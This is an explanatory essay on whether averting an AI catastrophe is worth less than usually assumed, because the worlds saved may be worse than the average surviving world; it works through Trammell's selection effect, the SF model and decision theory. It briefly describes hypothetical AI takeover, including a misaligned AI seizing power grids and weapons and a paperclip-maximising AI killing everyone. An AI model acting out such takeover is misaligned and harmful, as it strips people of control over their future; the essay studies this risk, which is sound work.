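# Marginal versus average value of averting catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI

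## How averting an AI catastrophe is usually valued

People who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence often justify the work by its expected value. They estimate how much an effort lowers the chance of catastrophe and multiply that by their estimate of what the future is worth if catastrophe is avoided. Because the future could be very long and hold very many people, even a tiny reduction in risk has an enormous benefit by this calculation. The dispute over marginal and average value concerns the estimate of what the future is worth. People usually use the value of an average future in which humanity survives. But an effort makes a difference only in worlds that would otherwise have ended in catastrophe, and those worlds, if saved, may be better or worse than the ones that would have survived anyway.

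A *saved world*, or marginal world, is a possible world in which a given effort prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The *average surviving world* is the mean value of the future over all worlds that avoid catastrophe, weighted by their probability. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys nearly all the value the long-run future could have had. Extinction is the clearest example. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a Forethought report by the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, offers a threshold for "nearly all". On its scale, extinction scores zero and an extremely good future, at the 99.99th centile of what one thinks could happen, scores 100%. A future within 0.1 percentage points of zero counts as near-worthless.

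The AI catastrophe people usually have in mind is *AI takeover*, in which humans lose control of the world to AI systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and a misaligned system is one for which that work has failed. A takeover need not kill everyone to count as an existential catastrophe. A misaligned AI might fill the future with things of no value and still keep some humans alive, much as humans have kept giant pandas alive.

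### The ordinary calculation

In its simplest form the calculation has two factors:

value gained = (fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (value of the future if there is no catastrophe)

Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 20%, a research programme lowers it to 19%, and the future without a takeover is worth 100 units. The programme is then worth 1 unit, or one hundredth of the value of that future.

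The best-known version of this reasoning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculated that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Trammell (2018) quotes this figure at the start of *Which World Gets Saved*, which challenges the method. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of one in a hundred million, and a hundred times a million lives is a hundred million lives, so the future at stake must hold at least 10^16 lives, which Bostrom regarded as a sober estimate.

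If the value of the future is one fixed number, it multiplies every option's reduction in risk equally, so ranking options by expected value gives the same order as ranking them by how much they lower the risk. Bostrom named the resulting rule *Maxipok* and offered it as a rule of thumb: when pursuing the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he argued that reducing existential risk should be priorities one through four for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare and is neutral about risk.

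Estimating the first factor raises the problem of marginal versus average impact, which is separate from that of marginal versus average value despite the similar name. People considering a career in AI safety sometimes divide the chance that the whole field prevents a catastrophe by the number of researchers. This gives the average impact of a researcher, but a newcomer needs the marginal impact, which is the difference one more researcher makes. In an invented example, 1,000 researchers lower the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 0.01 points each. If the first 500 would have achieved 9 of those points, and returns diminish logarithmically from there, the thousandth researcher adds only about 0.0014 points, a seventh of the average. Returns may instead increase for a while, since a large organisation can sometimes do what a few individuals cannot. These calculations cover only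 how far the risk falls, and not how much the world is worth in the cases where the effort succeeds.

The second number goes wrong if saved worlds differ from the average surviving world. To see where the difference enters, it helps to have the breakdown that MacAskill and Guive Assadi use in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay against Maxipok. Write P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the average value of the future given that it is avoided. Let the subscript *x* stand for taking an action and *b* for a baseline in which one wastes the time or money instead. The gain from the action is then

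(P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. The usual calculation includes only the first term.

Their example shows how much the second term can matter. In it, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse at every later time. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the expected value is 99 for doing nothing and 95 for the world government. The world government's existential impact is +1 and its trajectory impact is −5, so following Maxipok leads to the wrong choice.

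In that example the government damages the future, but the second term can also be negative when nobody does, and this case matters for valuing saved worlds. If the programme that lowers takeover risk from 20% to 19% saves worlds worth 20 units each, and the average world that survives without it is worth 100, the programme makes no world worse. But it adds some poor worlds to the pool of survivors, so the average value of a surviving world drops from 100 to about 99. The existential impact is +1, the trajectory impact is −0.8, and the true gain is 0.2, a fifth of the ordinary answer. The ordinary answer counts only the first term, which assumes that saved worlds are as good as the average surviving world.

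### If all surviving futures are about equally good

The assumption would hold if surviving futures hardly differed in value, because it would then hardly matter which of them an effort saved. MacAskill and Assadi call a view of this kind *Dichotomy*. It is the claim that the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe has a very strongly bimodal distribution, with much probability near zero, much around some high value, and little between, and that no action available to us could move outcomes outside these two clusters. Maxipok follows from Dichotomy given two modest further assumptions, that people can change the total probability of the bad cluster and that differences within a cluster are small compared with the gap between clusters. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful to the extent that likely futures vary continuously.

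One argument for Dichotomy draws on Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would converge on the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a society good enough to reach 1% of possible value would go on to reach something like 90%. They reply that a single immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments for it. A subtler version of the convergence argument holds that people's selfish wants run out as they grow richer, so even someone with a weak wish to do good should end up devoting most of a vast fortune to it. But some selfish wants do not run out, such as the wish to live as long as possible, and a rich civilisation acting on mistaken ideals might use its galaxies to build temples.

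A different argument is that the value of a future has a low upper limit. A future of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people seems to have much of the value that any future could have. If so, most civilisations that survive and avoid going badly wrong will end up close to the limit. But a hell ten times as large does seem about ten times as bad, so badness has no matching limit. MacAskill and Assadi count roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, and point out that on this view even a minuscule chance of a civilisation that devoted them all to suffering would make survival bad in expectation. Good futures therefore vary much less in value than bad ones, which gives more reason to ask what sort of world an effort saves.

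The last of their candidates is the idea that the best use of resources is so much better than any likely alternative that only futures devoted to it count for much. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they reject the argument that it must be true because most ways of arranging matter are worthless. Most ways of arranging matter are also not cars, yet General Motors makes cars. Even if the idea is right, it does little to support the ordinary calculation for AI takeover. The high cluster would contain only civilisations that pursue the best use. A world rescued from takeover could easily land in the low cluster, and one would still have to estimate how often rescued worlds do so compared with the rest.

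MacAskill and Assadi make two arguments against Dichotomy in general. The first is that different groups may divide up the resources of the future, perhaps by settling different star systems, and use them in very different ways. If the groups that use resources well hold 30% of them, the future is worth roughly 30% of the best possible, and that share could be any other percentage. The second is that someone who gives weight to several pictures of the future, some dichotomous and some not, should average them, and the average gives substantial probability to futures of intermediate value.

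The division of resources looks like a stronger objection to Dichotomy than uncertainty, which Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the essay, presents as perhaps the deepest problem. MacAskill and Assadi admit in the full essay that the averaging argument is too quick, because if the best futures are far better on the dichotomous picture than on the others, that picture could dominate the average. They answer that this reply requires a way to compare amounts of value across rival moral theories, that there is no agreed way to do so, and that the methods most favourable to the reply let ever more extreme theories dominate. That may well be right, but the averaging argument still depends on a hard and unsettled question. The division argument requires only that several groups with different values end up holding resources.

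Neither argument shows that saved worlds are worse than average. If Dichotomy is false, surviving worlds vary in value, but this does not establish whether an effort saves the good ones or the bad ones more often. The ordinary calculation could still be correct if the saved worlds were a representative sample of the surviving worlds.

### If saved worlds are a fair sample

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) explicitly states the fair sampling assumption as he reconstructs the case for longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and make it a good one. Longtermists expect that preventing extinction will add more probability to happy futures than to miserable ones. Pettigrew observes that they may reach this conclusion in two steps. They infer from the historical rise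 in human well-being that a long happy future is now likelier than a long miserable one, and then they assume that any intervention against extinction raises both probabilities in proportion to their previous values.

His model has four possible futures. He measures their value in utiles, where one utile is a year of human life lived with constant, extraordinary pleasure.

| Future | Value (utiles) | Probability before any intervention |
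|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99 in 100 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

In Pettigrew's example, a donation to an imaginary charity lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. He distributes that probability among the three futures in which humanity survives by increasing each one's probability by the same proportion. The happy future is initially a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so it gains a hundred times as much probability, and the donation is worth about a billion utiles.

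Changing one of these figures shows how much the proportional rule contributes. Suppose, as Pettigrew does not, that the miserable future is a hundred times as common among saved worlds as among surviving worlds generally. It would still occur in only about one saved world in 100,000, but that would completely cancel the value of the happy future, and the value of the donation would fall from about a billion utiles to about a million. The model is unusually sensitive because nearly all its value comes from two rare and opposite extremes. But many longtermists think most of the expected value of the future comes from unlikely, very large outcomes, and for them a small departure from proportionality could matter a great deal.

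The historical trend does not support the proportional step. The trend bears on how likely happy futures are overall, but the proportional step concerns only the worlds that were about to go extinct, and those may not share the trend to the same degree. Pettigrew's aim is to show that a moderately risk-averse person who accepts the longtermist's values should prefer to hasten extinction, because such a person gives extra weight to the long miserable future. He does relax proportionality for donors who deliberately spend some of their money on improving the odds of the better futures. That spending changes what happens in the surviving worlds, so this case leaves aside whether preventing extinction by itself favours one kind of world over another.

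### Which world gets saved

Trammell had raised that possibility in his November 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. He wrote that even if the future is very valuable on average, the future *given that we only just averted a particular risk* may not be, and that the answer will depend on the risk. The gap in average value between saved worlds and surviving worlds is a *selection effect*, which arises because efforts to avert catastrophe save some kinds of world more often than others.

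Trammell illustrated it with two hypotheses about human psychology. On the peaceful hypothesis, which he loosely credited to the psychologist Steven Pinker, violence will keep declining until it disappears. On the violent hypothesis, some anger and impulsiveness will always remain and will keep causing fights, torture and world wars. Answering comments, he explained that the hypotheses differ in how low violence can go. The peaceful hypothesis sets no lower limit, while on the violent one humanity might never do better than, say, one world war per century.

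An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful species as a violent one, so people who deflect asteroids save worlds that are no more violent than average. A war that ends humanity is much more likely if the violent hypothesis is true, so people who prevent nuclear war would save violent worlds disproportionately often. Trammell's example was the staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation.

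Suppose there is a 75% chance that people are peaceful and the future is worth +100, and a 25% chance that they are violent and the future is worth −100. The average future is then worth +50, and so is the average world saved from an asteroid. Suppose also that war would have a 2% chance of ending humanity if people are peaceful and a 20% chance if they are violent. Then about 77% of the worlds saved by preventing the war are violent, and the average saved world is worth about −54. Someone could therefore be right that the future is good in expectation and still do harm, in expectation, by preventing the war.

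In this extreme case, Trammell compared the risk of war to a fuse, which turns off the lights when the alternative is to let the family burn. His conclusion would also hold if both kinds of future were worth having but the violent one were worth less, because the comparison would still affect how to divide effort between asteroids and nuclear weapons.

A commenter on the nuclear example objected that much of the danger comes from accidents, and that an accidental catastrophe is little evidence of whether people are violent by nature. Trammell granted the point and allowed that there might be little difference between the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work and asteroid deflection, though the work still saves violent worlds somewhat more often as long as some of it is aimed at deliberate war. Other commenters doubted that human nature is fixed enough for the argument to work. The point about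 accidents applies to other risks too, because a selection effect needs a cause that both raises the risk and lowers the value of the future, and its strength depends on how much of the risk comes from that cause.

Trammell also saw that the effect could run the other way. If people try to lower the risk of war by making humanity more cooperative in general, the effort prevents a war only if it first achieves that cooperation, which is a sign that the saved world will go well. In the comments he said the same of attempts to widen the circle of beings that people care about, which would lower existential risk only by succeeding in other ways and so would tend to save good worlds. He left open how to estimate such conditional values, and whether one should treat one's own decision to work on a risk as evidence about what kind of world one lives in. Rival theories of rational choice disagree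 on the second question.

Trammell reported discussing the idea with MacAskill and with Toby Ord, another philosopher who has written at length on existential risk. Both told him it was a good point that they had not thought of. MacAskill and Trammell later took up the idea in Forethought's 2025 report. They multiply the probability of survival by the value of the future given survival, and argue that this value should usually be lower in worlds where someone's effort raised the probability.

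## The arithmetic of saved worlds

How much a given fall in risk is worth depends on which worlds it falls in. To work this out, divide the possibilities into *states*. A state is one of the conditions the world may be in, such as well run or badly run, and each state has its own risk of catastrophe and its own value if it survives. For each state, write

- p for the probability that the world is in that state,
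- r for the risk of catastrophe in that state,
- d for the amount by which the effort lowers that risk, and
- V for the value of the future in that state, given survival.

A catastrophe counts as zero. Without the effort, a state adds p(1 − r)V to the expected value of the future. With the effort, it adds p(1 − r + d)V. The difference is p·d·V, so the gain from the effort is

gain = Σ p·d·V

where Σ means adding up all the states. The formula covers efforts that change whether a state survives and leave V alone. If an effort also raised the value of a state's future by v, that state would add a further p(1 − r + d)v. Trammell's example of preventing war by making humanity more cooperative includes this extra term, because the cooperation would go on doing good after the danger had passed.

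The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the gain is also

gain = (mean of d) × (mean of V) + (covariance of d and V)

The mean of d is the fall in the total probability of catastrophe, so the first term looks like the ordinary calculation. The covariance measures how much d and V rise and fall together. It is negative if the effort lowers risk most in states with poor futures, and positive if it does so in states with good ones.

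### Three averages

The mean of V in that formula covers all the states and includes the value that doomed worlds would have had if they had survived. It is easy to confuse with the average value of surviving worlds, which gives less weight to dangerous states because fewer worlds survive in them. The average value of saved worlds weights the states in a third way.

| Average value of | Weight on each state |
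|---|---|
| All states | p |
| Surviving worlds | p(1 − r) |
| Saved worlds | p·d |

The gain always equals the fall in total risk multiplied by the average value of a saved world. Using the average value of a surviving world instead produces an error equal to the fall in risk multiplied by the difference between the two averages. For efforts that don't change V, this error equals MacAskill and Assadi's trajectory impact, which was −0.8 for the programme that lowered takeover risk from 20% to 19%.

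The ordinary calculation can be too high even when the covariance is zero. Suppose an effort lowers the risk by the same number of points in every state, so the average saved world is as good as the average over all states. If the badly run states are also the dangerous ones, catastrophe removes many of them, and the surviving worlds are better than that average.

Saved worlds are guaranteed to be a fair sample of surviving worlds if d is proportional to 1 − r, the chance of survival. Pettigrew's rule meets this condition because it raises the probability of every surviving future in the same proportion. An effort that followed this pattern would be strange, since it would lower the risk by the most percentage points in the states that were already safest. A safeguard that stops one in twenty catastrophes in every state instead makes d proportional to r, so it saves a larger share of worlds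 in more dangerous states.

### The SF model

MacAskill and Trammell apply this reasoning within a simple model in Forethought's 2025 report. They define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe, and they set aside value before 2100 on the longtermist ground that nearly all the value lies later. What remains is the product of three factors, which are the probability of surviving this century, the probability of then surviving for something like a billion years, and the value of the future if both happen. They assume that nobody can affect the second factor and that it is the same for every option. Multiplying every option by the same constant does not change their order, so they drop it. This leaves the SF model:

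expected value of the future ≈ S × F

*Surviving* (S) is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe this century. *Flourishing* (F) is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the best feasible future. In the model, the future after an existential catastrophe has roughly zero value.

The report counts a future as survival unless it is nearly worthless, so it classifies some similar-looking events differently. An AI takeover that destroys nearly all value lowers S, while one that leaves a future of modest value counts as survival with a low F. Risks of suffering on an astronomical scale also come under F. In *Supplement*, which reposts the report with its footnotes, MacAskill (2026) concedes that this can be unintuitive. The alternative was to divide futures by whether humans control them, but he finds that boundary very blurry, and a future that humans do not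 control need not be worthless.

The numerical example in Forethought's report has two equally likely states. It pairs high risk with a poor future because a world in great danger is probably going badly in other ways too.

| State | Probability | F | Risk of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 50% | 19% | 2% |
| Badly run | 50% | 1% | 38% |

The mean of F over the two states is 10% and the total risk is 20%. Now suppose someone learns that a catastrophe would have happened if they had not prevented it. This is much likelier in the badly run state, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The footnotes that MacAskill includes give the working:

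P(badly run | catastrophe prevented) = (0.38 × 0.5) / (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%

So 95% of saved worlds are badly run and 5% are well run, and the average F among them is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth about a fifth of what it would be worth if F were 10%.

The sum of p·d·V gives the same answer without Bayes' rule. To lower the total risk by one point, the effort must remove a twentieth of the risk in each state, which is 0.1 points in the well-run state and 1.9 points in the badly run one. The well-run state then contributes 0.5 × 0.001 × 19%, or 0.0095% of the value of the best feasible future. The badly run state contributes 0.5 × 0.019 × 1%, which is also 0.0095%. The total is 0.019%, compared with 0.1% if saved worlds had an F of 10%. One saved world in twenty is well run, but those worlds provide half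 the gain because each is worth 19 times as much as a badly run one.

F is a share of the best feasible future, so it can mislead if saved worlds have a different best feasible future. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1,000 units and the average one 100, so F is 10%. In saved worlds, the best might be worth only 200 and the average 40. F would seem to have doubled to 20%, although the average future would be worth less than half as much. MacAskill avoids this problem by measuring saved worlds against the original best feasible future, which gives them an F of 4% in this example.

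F can also be negative. Replying to a commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a post announcing the essay series, MacAskill (2025) said that worlds in which someone has successfully reduced existential risk are more likely to have futures worse than nothing. In the two-state example, a small change would make the rescue harmful. If the badly run future were worth −3% instead of 1%, the average saved world would be worth −1.9%, even though the mean over both states would still be 8%. Saved worlds become worthless on average when the badly run future is worth −1%.

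### How much of the discount depends on the numbers

MacAskill and Trammell compare the 1.9% with 10%, the mean over both states. The ordinary calculation uses the value of the average surviving world, which they do not work out. Their numbers imply that 61% of surviving worlds are well run, so the average surviving world is worth 12.0%. The SF model also needs this figure. The expected value of the future in the example is 9.62%, which is an S of 80% times an F of 12.0%. An F of 10% would give only 8%. Saved worlds are worth 6.3 times less than the average surviving world, so the correct comparison makes the discount somewhat larger than they report.

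The discount depends much more on an assumption in MacAskill's Bayesian calculation, namely that the chance of learning one has prevented a catastrophe equals the risk in each state (38% or 2%). This is correct if the effort always succeeds when a catastrophe is coming. If it succeeds less often, the 95% is still correct as long as the effort removes the same share of the risk in both states.

Other patterns produce very different results. The calculations below, which are not in the report, keep its two states and each lower the total risk by one percentage point. The gain is a percentage of the value of the best feasible future.

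| How the effort lowers the risk | Risk if well run | Risk if badly run | Average saved world | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the same share in both states | 2% → 1.9% | 38% → 36.1% | 1.9% | 0.019% |
| By the same number of points in both | 2% → 1% | 38% → 37% | 10% | 0.10% |
| In proportion to the chance of survival | 2% → 0.8% | 38% → 37.2% | 12.0% | 0.12% |
| Only in the well-run state | 2% → 0% | 38% → 38% | 19% | 0.19% |

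The second pattern removes half the risk in the well-run state and about a fortieth of it in the badly run one. For saved worlds to match the average surviving world, as in the third pattern, the effort must remove about 30 times as large a share of the risk in the well-run state as in the badly run one. This may be possible if people in a well-run world listen to safety researchers and people in a badly run world ignore them. We would need evidence from outside the example to know how often real efforts follow such a pattern.

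Eliminating all the risk in well-run worlds would also lower the total risk by only one point, and any further reduction would have to come from badly run worlds. On these numbers, an effort that lowers the total risk by more than about 1.6 points must save worlds that are worse, on average, than the surviving ones. A small project aimed at well-run worlds could therefore avoid the discount, but a programme to eliminate most of the risk could not.

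The discount would be much smaller if risk were less closely tied to bad government. Suppose the values stay at 19% and 1%, but the risks are 15% in the well-run state and 25% in the badly run one, which keeps the total at 20%. If an effort removes the same share of risk in both, the average saved world is worth 7.75% and the average surviving world 10.6%. The ordinary calculation is then too high by a factor of 1.4 instead of 6.3. MacAskill and Trammell offer their numbers as an illustration, and the fivefold figure comes from assuming that the badly run state is 19 times as dangerous as the well-run one and its future one-nineteenth as valuable.

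Even when every surviving future is worth having, an effort can lower the total risk and still do harm. Suppose it lowers the risk by three percentage points in the badly run state and raises it by one point in the well-run state. The total risk falls by one point, but the expected value of the future also falls, by 0.08% of the value of the best feasible future, because losing some well-run worlds outweighs saving a larger number of badly run ones.

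### Imagining only the worlds one saves

In the Bayesian version of the argument, people imagine that they have prevented a catastrophe, though they would probably never know if they had. Lukas Gloor, commenting in 2022 on *Which World Gets Saved*, wondered whether there was something "a bit fishy" about considering only the worlds where one's own contribution is decisive. A person deciding today whether to work on AI safety does not know that a catastrophe is coming, and it seems odd to value the work as though they did.

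But the calculation does not require that knowledge. The sum of p·d·V runs over every state, using the probabilities a person has before acting. Worlds that would survive anyway and worlds that end in catastrophe either way contribute the same value with the effort as without it, so they cancel when one subtracts. Similarly, someone deciding whether to insure a house considers what the policy would be worth after a fire, without having to believe that the house will burn down.

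In the two-state example, one can calculate the discount without referring to saved worlds. With the 20% risk, the expected value of the future is 9.62% of the best feasible future. Without it, survival would be certain in both states and the expected value would be 10%. Removing the risk therefore gains only 0.38 percentage points. The ordinary calculation multiplies 20% by the average surviving world's value of 12.0% and gets 2.4 percentage points, which is 6.3 times the actual gain.

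The sum also works when chance partly decides whether a catastrophe happens, even though it may then be impossible to say, even afterwards, which worlds the effort saved. The formula uses only the amount by which the effort lowers the probability of catastrophe in each state.

Supposing that an action succeeded is a convenient way to find the weights. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one commenter thought that the risk depends largely on factors such as how hard alignment is, which have little to do with how good the future would be. A defender of the argument replied that someone whose action reduced the risk would know that alignment was not impossibly hard. In the formula, states where alignment is impossible have a d of zero, so they contribute nothing even if no one ever learns which state they are in.

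Gloor's practical complaint is harder to answer. He wrote that he often used this kind of reasoning to compare projects but was not sure that he ever got a useful conclusion from it. He also suspected that the argument might undermine itself, since it matters most when people are very uncertain about the future, and such people are badly placed to have much impact. That does not seem to follow, because people can be unsure how good a future will be and still know how to make a catastrophe less likely. His doubt about usefulness is more serious, because changing the risks from 2% and 38% to 15% and 25% shrank the discount from 6.3-fold to 1.4-fold, and few people could say with confidence which pair is closer to the truth.

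### Whether one's own choice is evidence

A different worry is that the argument depends on a controversial theory of rational choice. Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* leaves open whether one's own decision to work on a risk is evidence about the world, and *causal decision theory* and *evidential decision theory* answer this question differently. A causal decision theorist asks what an act would bring about. Working on AI safety today cannot cause the world to have been well run all along, so the causal theorist leaves the probability of a well-run world unchanged. An evidential decision theorist asks what the expected value of the future is, given that one has performed the act. If people in well-run worlds are more likely to work on AI safety, then doing so is evidence that one's own world is well run.

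Causal and evidential decision theory agree on the discount. A causal decision theorist would calculate the gain as Σ p·d·V, which includes the full penalty for saving badly run worlds. Bayes' rule is used only to find what share of saved worlds is badly run. Evidential decision theory also updates the probabilities of the states on the choice itself, which adds a second quantity, the value of the news that the choice brings.

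In the comments, Trammell described a case where evidential decision theory could recommend trying to save the world while causal decision theory advised against it. In this case, saving the world would cause more harm than good in expectation, but seeing oneself try to save it would be evidence that the future, if it comes, will go well. He added that this was a generic application of the two theories and not very profound.

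The two-state example can show the sizes involved if we add some invented assumptions. Suppose the badly run future is worth −3% of the best feasible future, and the effort removes a twentieth of the risk in each state. For a causal decision theorist, the effort lowers the expected value of the future by 0.019% of the best feasible future, so it is not worth doing. Now suppose that a person who makes the effort should put the chance of a well-run world at 51%, and a person who declines should put it at 49%. For an evidential decision theorist, the expected value is 8.57% with the effort and 8.18% without it. The two-point difference in the probability of a well-run world outweighs the causal loss, so the effort now looks better by 0.39 percentage points, about twenty times the size of that loss.

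The decision to work on a risk could equally be bad news, since people may work on it because they have noticed signs of danger, which would suggest a badly run world. A commenter on Trammell's post was more hopeful, arguing that a choice to restrain malicious people is evidence that others will restrain them in future. Trammell declined to take a side on what counts as evidence for what, to avoid starting a big debate about decision theory. When a tiny correlation of uncertain sign can outweigh the whole effect of an effort, an evidential decision theorist needs a good estimate of that correlation before drawing any conclusion.

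A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* extended the disagreement to the assumption that extinction has zero value. On the evidential view, a choice made on Earth is also evidence about what similar civilisations elsewhere will choose, so it could be associated with great value even if humanity dies out. The commenter also pointed out that other civilisations might use the resources humanity left behind, which a causal decision theorist can also take into account. The commenter guessed that these considerations would add much complexity without changing the conclusions much.

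The two theories may have nearly the same practical implications for many people. A person who already knows what they believe about the risk, and what led them to care about it, has most of the evidence that their choice could provide. Making the choice would then tell them little more about the world, so its value as news would shrink towards zero.

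## The case that saved worlds are worse than average

The discount on saved worlds is large only if danger and poor futures tend to go together, which was an assumption in the two-state example. People who think real saved worlds would be worse than average have two main reasons. One is that the same failures that put a world in danger would also spoil its future. The other is that an AI that people only just managed to align might have slightly wrong goals, which some writers think could be worse than completely wrong ones. If either effect were strong enough, preventing a catastrophe could do harm even though the average future is good.

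### One cause for the danger and the poor future

The first reason, which MacAskill and Trammell give in Forethought's report, is that if someone successfully lowered existential risk, the risk was probably high, and a high-risk world is probably "a shambles in other ways, too". In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill gave a war between great powers as an example of what else might be going wrong.

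For AI, the shared cause could be a race. Suppose several companies and governments are competing to build the most capable system. Each fears that a rival will build it first, so each tests less than it would like, and they cannot reach a slowdown agreement that anyone trusts. This raises the risk of AI takeover. If the world avoids takeover anyway, the same companies and governments will have to decide who owns the resources of space, what legal rights AI systems have, and which goals advanced AI should pursue. They will still be competing and will still find it hard to make lasting agreements.

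MacAskill and Trammell do not spell this out, but other parts of their report support it. They point out that a single foundation or company can help prevent extinction by itself, for instance by funding alignment research or stockpiling protective equipment, while improving the long-run future more often takes regulation, perhaps international. They also think that people want to survive much more than they want distant generations to avoid moral mistakes. They estimate that Americans would together be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country, and see no comparable demand for putting other star systems to good use. If people cannot cooperate even to stay alive, they seem unlikely to cooperate on questions that few of them care about.

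This is a good reason to expect some link between danger and poor futures, but people disagree about how much they can infer about a society from high risk. MacAskill wrote that because most people really do not want to die, existential risk can be high only if there is a major failure of rationality. He was explaining why he expects survival to attract more attention than flourishing, but if he is right, a dangerous world is probably one where powerful people are deluded or reckless, and they would probably handle the future badly too.

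Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that major failures of rationality are normal when a problem requires foresight. For example, people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, even though ageing kills nearly everyone who doesn't die of something else first. MacAskill answered that most people almost never do something they know has a 5% chance of killing them, so if the risk were high, many politicians and AI company employees would still be failing badly at pursuing their own interests. Another commenter, David Mathers, doubted this because a company that holds back does not stop its rivals, so the situation resembles a tragedy of the commons. One overconfident company in the lead may also be enough to endanger everyone.

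Shah's reply weakens the common-cause argument more than Mathers's does. If nearly every possible world has the failure Shah describes, dangerous worlds are not much worse run than safe ones, and the selection effect is small. Surviving futures might all be worse than people hope, but saved worlds would not be much worse than the rest. If Mathers is right, the people in a dangerous world are not irrational, but the incentives that trapped them would still exist after the catastrophe was averted, when rivals were dividing up space.

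The argument also requires the bad conditions to last. A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* thought they might not, because if humanity nearly destroyed itself by ignoring the consequences of advances in AI, this would show that people are short-sighted now, but not that they always will be. Culture already changes behaviour a great deal, and behavioural science or changes to human biology might do much more over centuries. But MacAskill and Assadi argue in Forethought's essay against Maxipok that AI might lock in values and institutions within this century. If it does, the society that only just avoided a takeover will settle the future before it has had time to improve. MacAskill and Trammell do not discuss how long the bad conditions would last, so the common-cause argument is incomplete without an argument for early lock-in.

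A world saved late may also be worse than average because the danger has already damaged it. Trammell agreed with a reader that bunkers full of canned beans would save the world only after bombs had destroyed most of it, and that we could not expect such a world to do well. The AI equivalent would be a takeover that people reverse only after AI systems have seized power grids and weapons. In such cases, the saved world is worse even if its institutions were excellent beforehand.

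### Worlds where nobody else acted

In August 2025, MacAskill gave a sharper argument than the one in the report, in reply to the commenter who thought that the risk depends largely on how hard alignment is. Someone whose effort prevented a catastrophe knows that the risk could be lowered and that nobody else had already lowered it. In a well-run world, other people would have done so, and the effort would have made no difference. A world where the effort did make a difference is therefore probably badly run.

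This version requires only that badly run worlds leave more useful work undone, not that they face harder problems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in a well-run or a badly run state, and alignment is equally hard in both. Someone is deciding whether to carry out a safety measure that lowers the risk of takeover by five percentage points. Other people would carry it out anyway 90% of the time in the well-run state and 30% of the time in the badly run one.

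| | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody carries out the measure | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that other people carry it out | 90% | 30% |
| Risk without this person's effort | 15.5% | 18.5% |
| Fall in risk from this person's effort | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |

The two states are almost equally dangerous, yet seven out of eight saved worlds are badly run. If well-run and badly run worlds are worth 19% and 1% of the best feasible future, as before, the average saved world is worth about 3.3% and the average surviving world about 10.2%, so the ordinary calculation is too high by a factor of about three.

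The discount in this case applies only to one extra person, who saves mostly badly run worlds. The other people, who would have acted anyway, lower the risk by 4.5 points in the well-run state and 1.5 points in the badly run one, so three quarters of the worlds they save are well run, and the average value of all the worlds they save is 14.5%. MacAskill's argument therefore can't be used to judge whether AI safety research as a whole is worth having, because it applies only when everyone else's contribution is already in place.

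MacAskill states but does not defend the step from "nobody else did it" to "the world is badly run", and it is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. It would be a very bad sign if no one had thought to test a powerful AI system before releasing it, but a mathematical result might go unfound only because it is difficult. People can also be decisive by luck, because they happened to be in the right job when a decision came up. The example's two percentages for what other people would do could be far apart for routine precautions and almost equal for rare discoveries.

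He does not seem to regard the matter as settled. In the same discussion, he called the argument about saved worlds something of a throwaway in the essay series, but said it could be important if true and that he would like people to discuss it more.

### Near misses

A *near miss* is an outcome in which alignment almost succeeds or only just succeeds. A small improvement in alignment could produce many near misses, even in a well-run society. Suppose the quality of alignment varies from one possible world to another, and AI takes over wherever it falls below a certain level. A slight improvement everywhere would save the worlds that were just below that level and leave them just above it. The saved worlds would then have the least well-aligned AI of all the worlds that avoid takeover.

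The threshold implies that saved worlds tend to be narrow successes, but a separate argument is needed to show that narrow successes are worth less. If the AI has a slightly distorted version of human values and pursues it for billions of years, a narrow success could be much worse than a comfortable one. If the AI cares about what people actually meant, it might notice and correct its own mistakes, and a narrow success would then be about as good as any other.

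Some writers who prioritize preventing suffering argue that the loss could be extreme, and that a slightly wrong goal could be worse than a wholly alien one. The usual example of an alien goal is making as many paperclips as possible. An AI with this goal would kill everyone, because people are made of useful material and might interfere. But it would have no particular reason to create new minds, so the universe would then contain few beings that could feel anything.

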